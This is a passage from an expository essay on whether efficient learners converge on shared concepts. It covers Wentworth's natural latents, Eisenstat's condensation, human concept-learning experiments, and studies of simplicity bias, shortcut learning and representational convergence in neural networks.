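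Belief and value can still influence the same standard. If our ancestors learned mostly about things that fed or threatened them, their needs partly explain what seems simple to us. A designer's aims can also influence her choice of reference machine. Suppose the maker of the dishwashing robot chooses a machine with a built-in operation for solid objects. She may believe that kitchens are full of solid objects, which is an epistemic reason, or she may mainly want to avoid breakages, which is a practical one. Her reason doesn't change the length of any program on that machine, so a learner using it would acquire the same concepts from the same data either way. None of these arguments shows that a preference for short programs is itself a moral or social value, but they do allow values to influence which programs are short.

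## Theories on which efficient learners share concepts, 2020 onward

Designers with different aims may choose different reference machines, and nothing so far guarantees that their learners would form matching concepts. Two recent theories give conditions under which they would. John Wentworth's theory starts from the information that separate parts of the world share. Sam Eisenstat's starts from how to store information so that answering questions requires reading as little of it as possible.

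### What survives at a distance

Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, is the main proponent of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that many kinds of learner, including people and AI systems, will settle on the same summaries of the world, because only a little of the information about any one place is still available far away or much later.

The standard example is a gas in a sealed container. Collisions scramble the molecules so quickly that measurements of ordinary precision soon can't predict where any molecule will be. The total energy and volume stay the same, so the temperature and pressure remain useful. A learner predicting the gas's state a day ahead has nothing else worth remembering from today's measurements, whatever reference machine it uses. Similarly, the ripples on a mug of tea affect only the next second or two of video, while the mug's shape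 affects how it will look when it comes out from behind the kettle and how much tea it will hold in the afternoon.

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth distinguished abstraction, which is mostly about the structure of the world, from modularity, which is about a system's internal organisation. He wanted to be able to claim that training or evolution makes a system's modularity reflect the abstractions in the world, but he thought researchers did not yet have the right language for describing modularity. The hypothesis therefore requires both that there is a limited set of good summaries of the world and that learners build their models out of them. The theorems so far are mostly about the first requirement.

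Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite ordinary language as evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they hear it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes an account of concepts in terms of program length, starts from the similar observation that people on different continents formed matching concepts without coordination. But people also share a kind of brain, senses and many needs, so Quine could have explained the same facts by inheritance. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* adds that the boundaries of high-level concepts have often changed as inquiry progressed, which suggests that some widely shared concepts were not the best available.

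### Two conditions

Wentworth and Lorell's central idea is the natural latent. Divide the observations into parts X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, such as patches of a photograph or stretches of a video. A latent variable Λ is natural over these parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the parts are independent, so once you know Λ, no part tells you anything more about the others.
- Redundancy: you can still work out Λ when any one part is missing.

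The redundancy condition just stated lets you use all the remaining parts together to work out Λ. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorems use a stricter version, in which each part must be enough by itself. When there are only two parts, the versions are the same, because dropping one part leaves only the other.

The temperature of a gas meets both conditions, at least approximately, if the parts are well-separated chunks of the gas. Any chunk is enough to measure the temperature (redundancy), and once you know the temperature, you can predict almost nothing about one chunk's details from another's (mediation). If the parts are small patches of a picture of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour meets the redundancy condition, since any patch shows the colour. It probably fails the mediation condition, because neighbouring patches also share lighting and the line of the frame.

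Many sources have no natural latent, even an approximate one. An exact one exists only if you can calculate the same value from each part, and that value accounts for everything the parts have in common.

### A thousand coin flips

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

If 600 of 1,000 flips land heads, the estimated bias is 0.600. Dropping one of the heads changes the estimate to 599/999, or about 0.5996, and dropping one of the tails changes it to 600/999, or about 0.6006. Whatever the number of heads, dropping one flip moves the estimate by at most 0.001. The bias therefore nearly meets the weaker redundancy condition, but it falls far short of the stricter one because a single flip gives very little information about the bias.

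Wentworth and Lorell deal with the same problem for a die by grouping 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500. Either batch then gives a reasonable but imprecise estimate of the die's bias. With an unbiased coin, for example, the estimates from two batches of 500 flips will typically differ by two or three percentage points.

Their worked example avoids this difficulty by using the median, which is coarser. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and records the median, which in effect tells her whether most of the flips were heads. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely at the start, knowing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair.

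The median, however, fails the mediation condition. By a rough calculation, the two batches share nearly four bits of information, and the median accounts for only about one. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth, for example, would keep more of the shared information, but the rounded value would be harder to recover from one batch. Even this simple case requires choosing how much of one condition to give up for the other.

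### A guarantee of translation

The main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, whose models may have quite different latent variables. It makes three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob divide some of their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂.
- They give the same probabilities to everything that might happen in those parts.
- Each has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between the parts, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Alice's latent variable and also given Bob's.

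Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half holds because Bob's variable contains all the information the two parts share. That includes Alice's variable, which can be worked out from either part alone, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.

For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable. The parts are trivially independent given X₁, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well, as the redundancy condition requires.

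If the conditions fail only slightly, the conclusion still holds approximately. In Carol's case, the bias mediates exactly and the median is redundant to within 0.058 bits, so the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

In the kitchen camera example, let X₁ be the video before the mug goes behind the kettle and X₂ the video after it comes out. Both clips show the colour of the glaze. If two learners make the same predictions and each fully explains what the clips have in common, both learners' models must contain the colour in some form. The invariance theorem doesn't imply this, because it restricts only the lengths of the learners' programs.

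The guarantee also applies when a better scientific theory replaces an old one. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, its natural latents will still be functions of whatever the better theory uses to explain the connection between those parts.

### What the theorem leaves out

Both clips also show the tiles and the sensor's fixed noise pattern. The noise pattern is as redundant as anything in the video, so every model that explains the connection between the clips must contain it too. The natural latent between the clips, if there is one, is everything they have in common, taken together. The theorem gives no way to divide it into a mug, some tiles and a faulty sensor.

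It also does not limit the time needed to translate. Bob could store the colour in a form that no computer could unscramble in the life of the universe, and Alice's variable would still be a function of his. The earlier results on one-way functions show why this matters to an observer with limited computing. So a function from Bob's model to Alice's may not give Bob or an outsider a concept they can use.

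The assumption of equal predictions is also hard for learners with limited computing to meet. For example, a learner with less time may treat pseudorandom digits as noise when a faster learner can predict them exactly.

Limited memory gives the hypothesis some support. The natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the parts independent, meaning that every other such variable determines it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have the intuition, which they don't prove, that learners that must predict using a channel of limited capacity will often represent natural latents. If the two clips share 200 bits of information, a learner that can carry exactly 200 bits from one to the other must carry only that information to predict as well as possible. A learner that can carry only 50 bits must leave some out, and what it should leave out depends on its loss function, as it did when one bit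 had to serve for both colour and poison.

### Notebooks at an information desk

Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which he published in 2025, does specify how to divide information into parts. Abram Demski's essay *Condensation* explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, then works out the answers. The goal is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch, regardless of how much shelf space the notebooks take up or how much thinking the clerk has to do.

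*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Three more flips determine three words, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The three words contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The questions are "What is word 1?", "What is word 2?" and "What is word 3?".

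The table shows how many bits are fetched under each of four ways to organise the notebooks. The first row, which represents ordinary compression, is an addition to Kirchner's example.

| Notebooks | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One full notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| A topic notebook with tags for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
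| A topic notebook with tags for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible (the entropy of the answers) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Compression stores everything in four bits, the minimum, but a visitor who wants one word has to take all four. Separate notebooks use few bits for one word but waste bits on several, because each repeats the topic. The third arrangement has a notebook for the topic but the wrong tags, so the notebook for word 1 has to include the topic again. Only the last arrangement reaches the minimum every time. It does so by storing the topic separately as a reusable piece of information, which is close to what a concept is supposed to be here. Kirchner concludes that a concept needs a scope, the set of things it is about, as well as content.

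This works only if visitors sometimes ask several questions at once. If every visitor asked about a single word, separate notebooks would work just as well, and there would be no reason to make the topic a separate piece.

### Two scores and a perfect arrangement

In Eisenstat's own version, the answers to the questions are random variables, which he calls given variables, and the notebooks are latent variables. He scores an arrangement in two ways.

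The simple score adds up the entropies of the latent variables that a set of questions calls for. It counts the full contents of every notebook, as if a clerk had to be able to read each one without the others. Suppose the notebooks for words 1 and 2 each spell out "cat" in full, which takes two bits. The topic notebook takes one bit, so the simple score for words 1 and 2 is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 bits. But the clerk always fetches the topic notebook along with these two, so they need not repeat its contents. The conditioned score counts only what each notebook adds to the more general ones above it, which here is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits.

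Shannon's theorem implies that neither score can be lower than the entropy of the answers. Eisenstat calls a condensation "perfect" if its conditioned score equals that entropy for every set of questions, and "simply perfect" if its simple score does too.

In a perfect condensation, you can recover each latent variable from any single answer it contributes to, a property that closely resembles redundancy. For example, "cat" alone is enough to tell you that the topic is animals. This is because someone who asks only about word 1 gets notebooks containing exactly as much information as the word itself. The notebooks determine the word, and since they contain no extra information, the word must also determine the notebooks.

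This requirement is strict, and some very simple systems cannot meet it. Suppose a kitchen light has a switch by each of two doors and is on when the switches match. We can ask whether each switch is up and whether the light is on. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, any two of these answers are independent but determine the third, so the three answers together contain only two bits.

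If each answer has its own notebook, someone who asks all three questions needs three bits instead of two. We could instead leave out the lamp's notebook and tag both switch notebooks for the lamp as well. Then someone who asks only about the lamp needs two bits instead of one, and everyone else needs only the minimum. But we could equally leave out one switch's notebook and work out that switch's position from the lamp and the other switch. People think of the switches as controlling the lamp, but the arrangement that matches this view scores no better than the others.

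### How closely two condensations agree

Eisenstat's main theorem is that two systems of latent variables must approximately correspond if both are approximately perfect condensations of the same given variables. Kirchner notes that this correspondence is cumulative, so two condensations may divide information differently between a general notebook and a more specific one, but the combined contents of the two notebooks are the same in both condensations.

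In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) examines what happens when the conditions hold less strictly. One example uses a collection of dice with different unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of two dice, and each die contributes to many observations. No observation shows a die by itself, but the individual biases still make good latent variables. If no two dice contribute to nearly the same set of observations, the latent variables in two good condensations should match one to one, with each matched pair corresponding to the same die.

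In other cases the match is looser, and two learners can have the same information without having the same concepts. Suppose a point moves up or down at random for 1,000 steps. One learner summarises its path by the position at step 500, then at steps 250 and 750, and so on down to smaller intervals. Another starts with step 400, then uses steps 200 and 700, and so on. Both summaries work equally well, because once you know where the point was at any step, knowing the earlier path doesn't help you predict the later one. But neither summary contains the other, and we can only estimate each position in one from a few of the finer positions in the other.

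Eisenstat suspects that visual scenes cause trouble too. In his example, we might want one latent variable for a tree's position and rough shape, and others for its branches. For the theorem to distinguish these variables, the tree's shape must be recoverable without seeing a particular branch, and it may not be if that branch is large. The same goes for a mug and its handle. Eisenstat says there is reason to think that the colours at different points of a scene often have no condensation of the strict kind he defines. The kitchen stream consists of such colours, so the strongest agreement results may well not apply to it.

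### Whole digits and single flips

Condensation also has an algorithmic version, which replaces random variables with particular strings of digits, as Kolmogorov complexity does. This version handles biased coins poorly. Suppose each question is about one flip of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. The entropy of a flip is about 0.08 bits if we know the bias, so the probabilistic version gains a lot from a latent variable for the bias. But in the algorithmic version, each answer must be written as a 0 or a 1, which takes a whole digit however predictable the flip is, so it gains nothing from a latent variable for the bias.

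We could let each question ask about a hundred flips at a time, since a string of a hundred predictable flips has a short description. But someone who wants one flip must then fetch all hundred, which is the problem condensation was supposed to solve. We could instead count common symbols as shorter than rare ones, so that even a single predictable flip takes only a fraction of a bit. Nobody has fully worked out this second proposal.

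### A first trial

The theory describes a good arrangement but not how to find one. Kirchner tried using the conditioned score to compare ways of extracting candidate concepts from small language models. One was a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active. Another was principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which the network's activity varies most. Random directions served as a control.

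On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score, well ahead of the other methods. It also won on the openings of children's stories, by a smaller margin. Principal component analysis won a third test, in which the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. With only four yes-or-no features, principal component analysis made broad divisions of the 50 words, while the sparse autoencoder used each feature for one particular word.

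No method found much in random 12-word passages from the web. Kirchner does not conclude from this that ordinary text lacks shared concepts. The trial's questions were about positions in the passage, such as "What is the third word?", and the third word has no consistent role across random passages. Questions about noun phrases or clauses might have given a different result. Kirchner also says the trial did not test the main theorem, because it did not check whether two good condensations agree.

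### Who chooses the questions

Kirchner chose positions rather than phrases, and anyone who uses the theory has to make a similar choice. Demski suggests interpreting the given variables as questions that interest us. He reports that Eisenstat avoided calling them observable variables, because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Learners therefore have to share the same questions before they can agree on concepts. Natural latents depend on a similar choice, since Alice and Bob have to divide their observations into the same parts.

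The list of questions can reflect a designer's aims. The maker of the dishwashing robot may not ask any question that distinguishes a mug from a china sugar bowl. If the café owner also asks what people drink from, marking which vessels are cups in the notebook may save a good deal of text.

In a perfect condensation, the best arrangement doesn't depend on the questions' weights, which reflect how often people ask each one. The last arrangement of the three words is at least as good as the others in every column of the table, so it stays the best whether visitors mostly want one word or mostly want all three. Two designers who agree on the list of questions could therefore disagree completely about which matter most and still have reason to organise the information in the same way. This is the strongest reply so far to the view that efficient representation depends on what its designer values.

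The result holds only when a perfect or nearly perfect condensation exists. In the light-switch example, every way of storing the information makes some question take more of it to answer than necessary, and the best way depends on which questions people rarely ask. If nobody asks about the lamp alone, we should store the states of the switches and work out the lamp's state from them.

We also cannot avoid choosing a list by including every possible question. A list of every yes-or-no question about the counter contains many sets of three that behave like the switches and the lamp, so it has no perfect condensation. Watanabe found that some pairs of things are more similar than others only after someone has favoured some predicates over others. Condensation likewise requires someone to favour some questions, but in good cases those questions don't need to be ranked.

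Demski says that Eisenstat regards Wentworth's theory as too objective. Eisenstat wants to explain what different agents have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. But Demski points out that the mathematics does not yet reflect this view, because it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables.

Demski himself points out that the theory ignores computing time, so it describes efficient use of information but not a learner with limited time. The rule about tags also seems artificial to him. A clever clerk could treat any combination of questions as one complicated question and keep a separate compressed answer for each combination. That would keep fetching to a minimum and eliminate shared notebooks, but it would need a lot of shelf space. Demski suggests that a better theory might balance the amount of storage against the amount of fetching.

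### Missing links in the hypothesis

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's work. They argued that his main theorems at the time were about infinite limits, while real systems are finite. They also found no proof of the central claim that most learners would use the same abstractions, and they thought the programme had too few experiments.

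The 2025 paper answers the objection about limits fairly well, since its theorems cover finite systems and quantify the error to expect. It only partly supports the central claim, because the translation theorem applies to learners that already have the right kind of latent variables and does not establish whether training would produce them. As evidence that it would, Wentworth and Lorell cite signs of convergence between trained networks.

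### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

Another objection is that even pressure and temperature are natural only for some observers. Pressure seems useless to someone who cares about the position of one particular molecule, because knowing the pressure doesn't reveal where that molecule is.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that no other summary would do better. Nobody using instruments of ordinary precision can predict where the molecule will be tomorrow. The person with the unusual interest has no new abstraction to learn, because the information they want has been lost.

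This is a good reply about goals, but it depends on how precise the observer's instruments are. An observer with much finer instruments could follow the molecule for longer and would have more to remember. So what counts as a good summary depends partly on what the observer can detect, and a kitchen camera that recorded heat would need different summaries.

People have overcome some of the limits of their senses. We cannot see heat, but we built cameras that detect it, and we now use concepts that we would never have formed with our eyes alone. A learner that does not know in advance what it will need has a reason to extend its senses in the same way, and to keep summaries that serve many purposes. Learners that start with different senses and goals might then become more alike. This argument is plausible for a scientist, or for an AI system that can build instruments and run experiments,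 but it is weak for a program limited to one fixed camera.

Memory limits raise a harder problem, because every way of dividing the world into parts may have its own natural latent, and there could be far more of these than any learner can store. Each learner will keep the ones that are useful to it. Wentworth's defenders can say that a capable learner could still pick up the others when it needed them, as people learn the concepts of a new trade. But some concepts rest on many others, and a learner with limited time might never acquire all the concepts it needs first.

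## Tests on people and on trained networks

People and neural networks both learn with limited time and memory. Researchers have tested whether each favours short descriptions, first in people and later in networks, and whether the two learn the same concepts.

### Six ways to sort eight objects

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied how people learn concepts that depend on three yes-or-no features. Three features give eight kinds of object, and each concept in the study covered four of them. If we ignore which feature plays which role, these concepts fall into six types, numbered I to VI. People found type I easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI.

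Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, explained this order by Boolean complexity. This is the number of times a formula has to mention a feature when we make it as short as possible, using only "and", "or" and "not". For example, "round and dark, or round and not dark" mentions features four times, but it means the same as "round", so its complexity is 1. Here are the six types, with roundness, darkness and size as the features:

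| Type | What belongs | Feldman's length |
|---|---|---|
| I | round things | 1 |
| II | things that are both round and dark, or neither | 4 |
| III | large round things and small dark things | 6 |
| IV | things with at least two of: round, dark, large | 6 |
| V | round things that are dark or large, and things with none of the three features | 6 |
| VI | things with exactly one of the three features, or all three | 10 |

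These lengths put the types in the same order as people did. But Feldman found the formulas by heuristic methods, because no practical method is known for finding the shortest formula in every case, and two of his formulas can be shortened. "Large and round, or not large and dark" describes type III with four mentions of a feature instead of six, and "round and either dark or large, or dark and large" describes type IV with five. Type III then ties with type II, although people find type II easier, so the match is less exact than Feldman reported. Type I is still the simplest and type VI the most complex.

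His own experiments covered 41 types of concept with three or four features. Each concept split the objects into two groups, the smaller of which had two to four objects. The 215 participants saw drawings of amoebas that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. They viewed all the members of an invented species above all the non-members for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified all the amoebas one at a time. Most concepts came in two versions, with either the smaller or the larger group as the species.

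People did worse as complexity rose, and they did better when the smaller group was the species. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Complexity explained between 37% and 98% of the variation within a set of concepts, depending on the set. But two of the six sets contain only three types of concept, and a straight line can easily pass close to three points.

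The preference for small groups also explains the old finding that people learn "round and dark" more easily than "round or dark". The two rules are equally complex, but "and" picks out one of the four combinations and "or" picks out three. Earlier psychologists took the difference as a sign that logical complexity doesn't predict difficulty.

Feldman concluded that the difficulty of a concept reflects its intrinsic mathematical complexity and not some uniquely human bias. The first half of this claim is hard to accept as stated, because the formula lengths depend on the choice of "and", "or" and "not" as the basic operations. Suppose we add "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Type II then needs only two mentions of features, since it is the opposite of "either round or dark but not both". Type VI needs only three, because applying exclusive or to all three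 features gives exactly the objects with one feature or three. Type VI, which people find hardest, would therefore tie for the simplest of the types that depend on all three features, since none of them can need fewer than three mentions.

The experiments show a bias, because people find concepts hard in roughly the order we would expect if their reference machine had short encodings for "and", "or" and "not" but not for exclusive or.

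The other limitation is the kind of concept tested. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, thought Feldman had established an important result in a restricted domain, and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of concepts. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, extended it a little by testing categories that occupied regular or irregular regions of a two-dimensional space. Description length again gave a good account of how well people learned them. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, a later review of this evidence, remarks that simplicity still played surprisingly little part in theories of concept learning. Most of those theories hold that people store examples and compare new things with them, without forming a summary.

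### Learning a language from correct sentences

Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, applied universal induction itself to language learning. Children hear mostly correct sentences and get little feedback on their mistakes. Many linguists have argued that nobody could learn a grammar from such evidence without innate knowledge of language. A child who adopts too permissive a grammar will never hear a sentence that contradicts it, so nothing seems to force a correction.

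A learner that minimizes description length can treat the absence of a construction as evidence against it. If a permissive grammar reserves a tenth of its probability for sentences that nobody says, it gives each sentence the child hears only nine-tenths of the probability that a stricter grammar would, so it needs about 0.15 more bits to record each one. If the extra rule that excludes the unused sentences takes 100 bits to state, the stricter grammar gives the shorter total description after about 660 sentences.

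For the general result, Chater and Vitányi assume that a computer program with random input generates everything the learner hears. They use a theorem Solomonoff proved in 1978, which says that if the shortest program for the source has K bits, the expected sum of the squared errors in the learner's probabilities over the whole endless sequence is at most about 0.35 × K. If K were 10,000, the learner could expect its probabilities to be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 350,000 binary digits, or about 43,000 letters of text at eight digits per letter.

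The real K would be far larger, because predicting what people say requires knowledge of the world as well as the grammar. But the total is finite whatever K is. Chater and Vitányi also prove that the same learner can judge which sentences are grammatical, to any desired accuracy, and can produce language much like what it has heard.

They say that none of this shows that children learn this way. Their learner does calculations that no computer can do, and it can have as much data as it needs. Their result is best seen as a reply to the claim that no amount of the evidence children hear could be enough.

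Chater and Vitányi also consider the choice of reference machine. Several standard ways of writing grammars take at most a few thousand bits to define, so starting with the wrong one puts a learner at most that far behind, and they expect enough data to overcome this disadvantage. In the example above, a disadvantage of 1,000 bits would last for about 6,600 sentences, which is no great obstacle for a child learning a grammar over several years but would be a serious one for the three-year-olds who learned a new word from one example. The choice of machine therefore matters much more for explaining how people learn single concepts quickly than how they learn a whole language slowly.

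### Which operations people find basic

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, point out that Nelson Goodman's problem about grue applies to concept learning, because a concept is simple only relative to some machine's set of basic operations. They use this dependence to work backwards from the concepts people find easy to the operations people use.

For example, we can build every concept that uses "and", "or" and "not" from a single operation, "not both". On a machine with only this operation, "not both circle and blue" is one of the simplest possible combinations of two features. "Circle and blue" is more complicated, because we have to write "not both circle and blue" twice and apply "not both" to the two copies. Participants in the experiment were more accurate with "circle and blue", which suggests that their minds don't work like that machine.

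Such comparisons are not conclusive. A concept that applies to few objects is easier to guess, and a participant can score well by learning a slightly different concept, such as "one of the largest" instead of "the only largest". The researchers therefore compared whole patterns of answers with a model's predictions.

The online experiment had 1,596 participants and 108 concepts. Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word from an alien language. In each of 25 rounds, they saw a set of one to five objects that varied in shape, colour and size, said which ones were wudsy, and then learned the right answers. Some concepts depended only on an object's own features, while others depended on the rest of the set, such as "the same shape as a blue object". On average, 78% of the answers were right, compared with the 56% expected from guessing "wudsy" at the correct rate.

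The model of the learner has a grammar that combines basic operations into rules. It gives each rule a prior probability, which is lower for rules that take more steps to build, and updates that probability using the examples. It also allows for guessing and for forgetting older examples. Piantadosi and colleagues used two sequences of examples for each concept. They fitted each candidate grammar to people's answers on one sequence and tested it on the other, so fitting chance patterns in the first sequence did not improve a grammar's test result.

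The best match was a set of logical operations larger than the minimum needed. It included quantifiers over objects, as in "there is another object of the same shape", but not second-order quantifiers, which range over properties or sets of objects. The method also estimates how readily people use each operation, so the set can include some that they use less readily.

These experiments are the most direct evidence we have about the human reference machine. The invariance theorem is little help here because the rules in the experiments are only a few operations long, while the theorem's constant has to cover the definitions of any operations that one machine has and the other lacks. Every difference in difficulty that the experimenters measured could be smaller than that constant.

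The model also learned some concepts in stages. Given examples of a word meaning "there is a smaller blue object", it first guessed that the word meant the largest size, then any object with a smaller one in the set, and finally the right rule. A learner that prefers simple rules will make systematic mistakes while learning a complex one, so some of people's mistakes may be reasonable. A learner with little time or data could stop at an early guess.

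Overlan, Jacobs and Piantadosi (2017), in *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, used pictures of solid objects made from five kinds of part. In one concept, the left and right parts matched and the middle one differed. In another, the object was a ring of four identical parts with a different part in the centre. Each of the 120 participants saw three examples of one concept, then judged 24 more objects.

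The researchers modelled a concept as a short program that makes random choices and produces a member of the concept each time it runs. A learner that uses such programs can prefer a narrow concept even if it takes longer to state. Suppose all three examples begin with the same part, followed by two identical parts. The narrow concept, which fixes the first part, has 4 possible members, while the broader concept, which lets it vary, has 20. If the examples are independent random draws, they are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times more probable under the narrow concept, which is enough to offset about seven extra bits of program length.

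This model predicted people's judgments significantly better than two models that compared new objects with the stored examples, one of which measured similarity using features from a deep neural network for images. The model also fit better when it could give a part a temporary name and refer back to it without lengthening the program. This suggests that naming and reusing a part is another operation that adds little to a program's length on the human machine.

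In all of these experiments, the researchers had already done much of the work that the kitchen learner would have to do. Participants saw separate objects that differed in a few obvious ways, so nobody had to discover that the world contains objects, or that shape matters more than the grain of the screen. The participants were also adults, and Piantadosi and colleagues allow that some of the operations they used may have been learned in childhood. They add that many everyday concepts, especially of natural kinds, may not be logical rules. People do seem to favour short rules when they combine familiar features, but these experiments can't show whether the features themselves come from a preference for short descriptions.

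### Do networks favour short programs?

Researchers can control everything a neural network learns from, which they cannot do with a person. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs for a small universal machine, ran them for a limited number of steps, and trained several kinds of network to predict the output. Larger networks generally predicted better, and some of what the networks learned from this data carried over to other kinds of sequence.

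The training data contained no human sentences or photographs, so the networks could not have copied human concepts. That makes the design valuable, but the experiment measured only the networks' predictions, not what their internal parts corresponded to. The networks also learned from programs for one particular machine. The researchers chose that machine and the limit on running time, and a different machine would have made different patterns common.

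Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) asked whether neural networks tend to compute simple functions before any training. Their networks took several yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output. Mingard's team set the weights at random many times and recorded how often each function came up. Sterkenburg describes this work in the conclusion of his 2026 chapter.

We can write such a function as a string of digits by listing its output for each possible input. With seven inputs, the string has 128 digits, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If all were equally likely, we would almost never see one with a noticeable pattern. But the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with a method from the Lempel-Ziv family of compression algorithms, which shorten a string by finding repeated pieces.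 Other complexity measures and other ways of drawing the random weights gave similar results.

Mingard and colleagues suggest that this bias towards simplicity helps explain why networks generalise well, since real data tend to be simple too. Goldblum and colleagues had made a similar argument about real data the year before. Mingard and colleagues also compare the bias with universal induction, because both include every hypothesis in principle and give exponentially more weight to simple ones. They call Lempel-Ziv complexity a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity.

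Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting and possibly significant, but he objects to treating the networks' prior as a stand-in for "the" universal prior. The experiment found a resemblance between one kind of network and one type of compression. Favouring short descriptions of some sort does not give the network, or any other computable learner, the guarantee that universal induction has. He recommends asking which kinds of data suit this particular bias and which do not.

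I find no good answer to this in the experiment itself, though it is relevant that several complexity measures agreed.

The agreement makes the bias look less like an accident of one algorithm. Still, all the measures were computable and designed by people, and a function with a short program can be hard for a network to learn. One example is the many-input version of type VI, in which the task is to tell whether an odd number of inputs from a hidden group are switched on. A short program can compute the answer, but in 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that the usual training method fails to learn it.

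*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) makes the stronger claim that training a language model approximates the universal prior. It describes a program that reproduces a text from the trained model, a compressed version of the text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. Training improves the model's predictions of the text, which shortens the compressed version and therefore the program.

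But the model itself is usually by far the longest component. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes 16 billion bits to write down. Wan and Mei remove this length by building the trained weights into the reference machine. Everything the model has learned from human writing then counts as part of the machine and adds nothing to the length of any program. We could do the same with a model that had learned only the flicker of the kitchen's fluorescent tube, so the construction illustrates Sterkenburg's objection.

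Wan and Mei also derive the advice that prompts should use the examples on which the model has least confidence in the right answer. This worked better than choosing high-confidence examples in tests on spam, emotions and news topics. The advice is useful, but showing a learner what it gets wrong would also make sense under many other theories.

### Shortcuts

A bias toward simplicity can lead a network away from human concepts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. If nearly every photograph of a cow has grass in it, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it will miss a cow on a beach.

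In an earlier experiment, Geirhos and others showed people and networks pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while standard networks trained on photographs mostly answered "elephant". Texture was a real regularity in the photographs, so the networks could name objects accurately while grouping them by a different property from the one people use.

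The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of various paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A network of the same design, trained on these pictures, relied mostly on shape, so the difference must have come from the data.

Harshay Shah and colleagues tested simplicity more directly in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using datasets they built so that a simple feature and a more complex one both predicted the label. The networks often relied on the simple feature alone, even when the complex one was just as predictive. For the kitchen learner, the simple feature might be the white patch that most mugs make against the counter, and the complex one might be the shape that lets them hold tea. A learner that relied on the white patch could label every mug correctly for months and then fail to recognize a black one.

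Shortcuts show that a rule can be simple and succeed on the training data without being the human concept. They don't show that simplicity always leads away from human concepts, because people use shortcuts too, and more varied data can remove a particular shortcut.

### Signs of convergence, and some doubts

Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are nevertheless converging on a shared representation of the world. For each picture in a captioned collection, they found the other pictures that an image network represented most similarly, and the captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. They measured agreement by how many of those captions belonged to the similar pictures. Better language models showed more agreement with image networks, even though the two kinds of network had learned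 from different types of data.

They offer three reasons to expect this. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find a good one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. Only the third reason concerns simplicity, and the comparison does not separate its effect from those of the other two.

The agreement was also far from complete. The best scores between language and image networks were about 0.16 out of 1, which means that lists of ten neighbours had one or two entries in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or a real difference. They note that researchers may be steering their systems toward human ways of representing things.

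In the 2025 paper *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha and colleagues found a way to translate one text model's internal codes into another's without any examples of the same text in both codes. This would be very difficult unless the two sets of codes had a similar overall arrangement, so it is good evidence that text models agree with each other. But all of these models had learned from human writing, which may explain the agreement.

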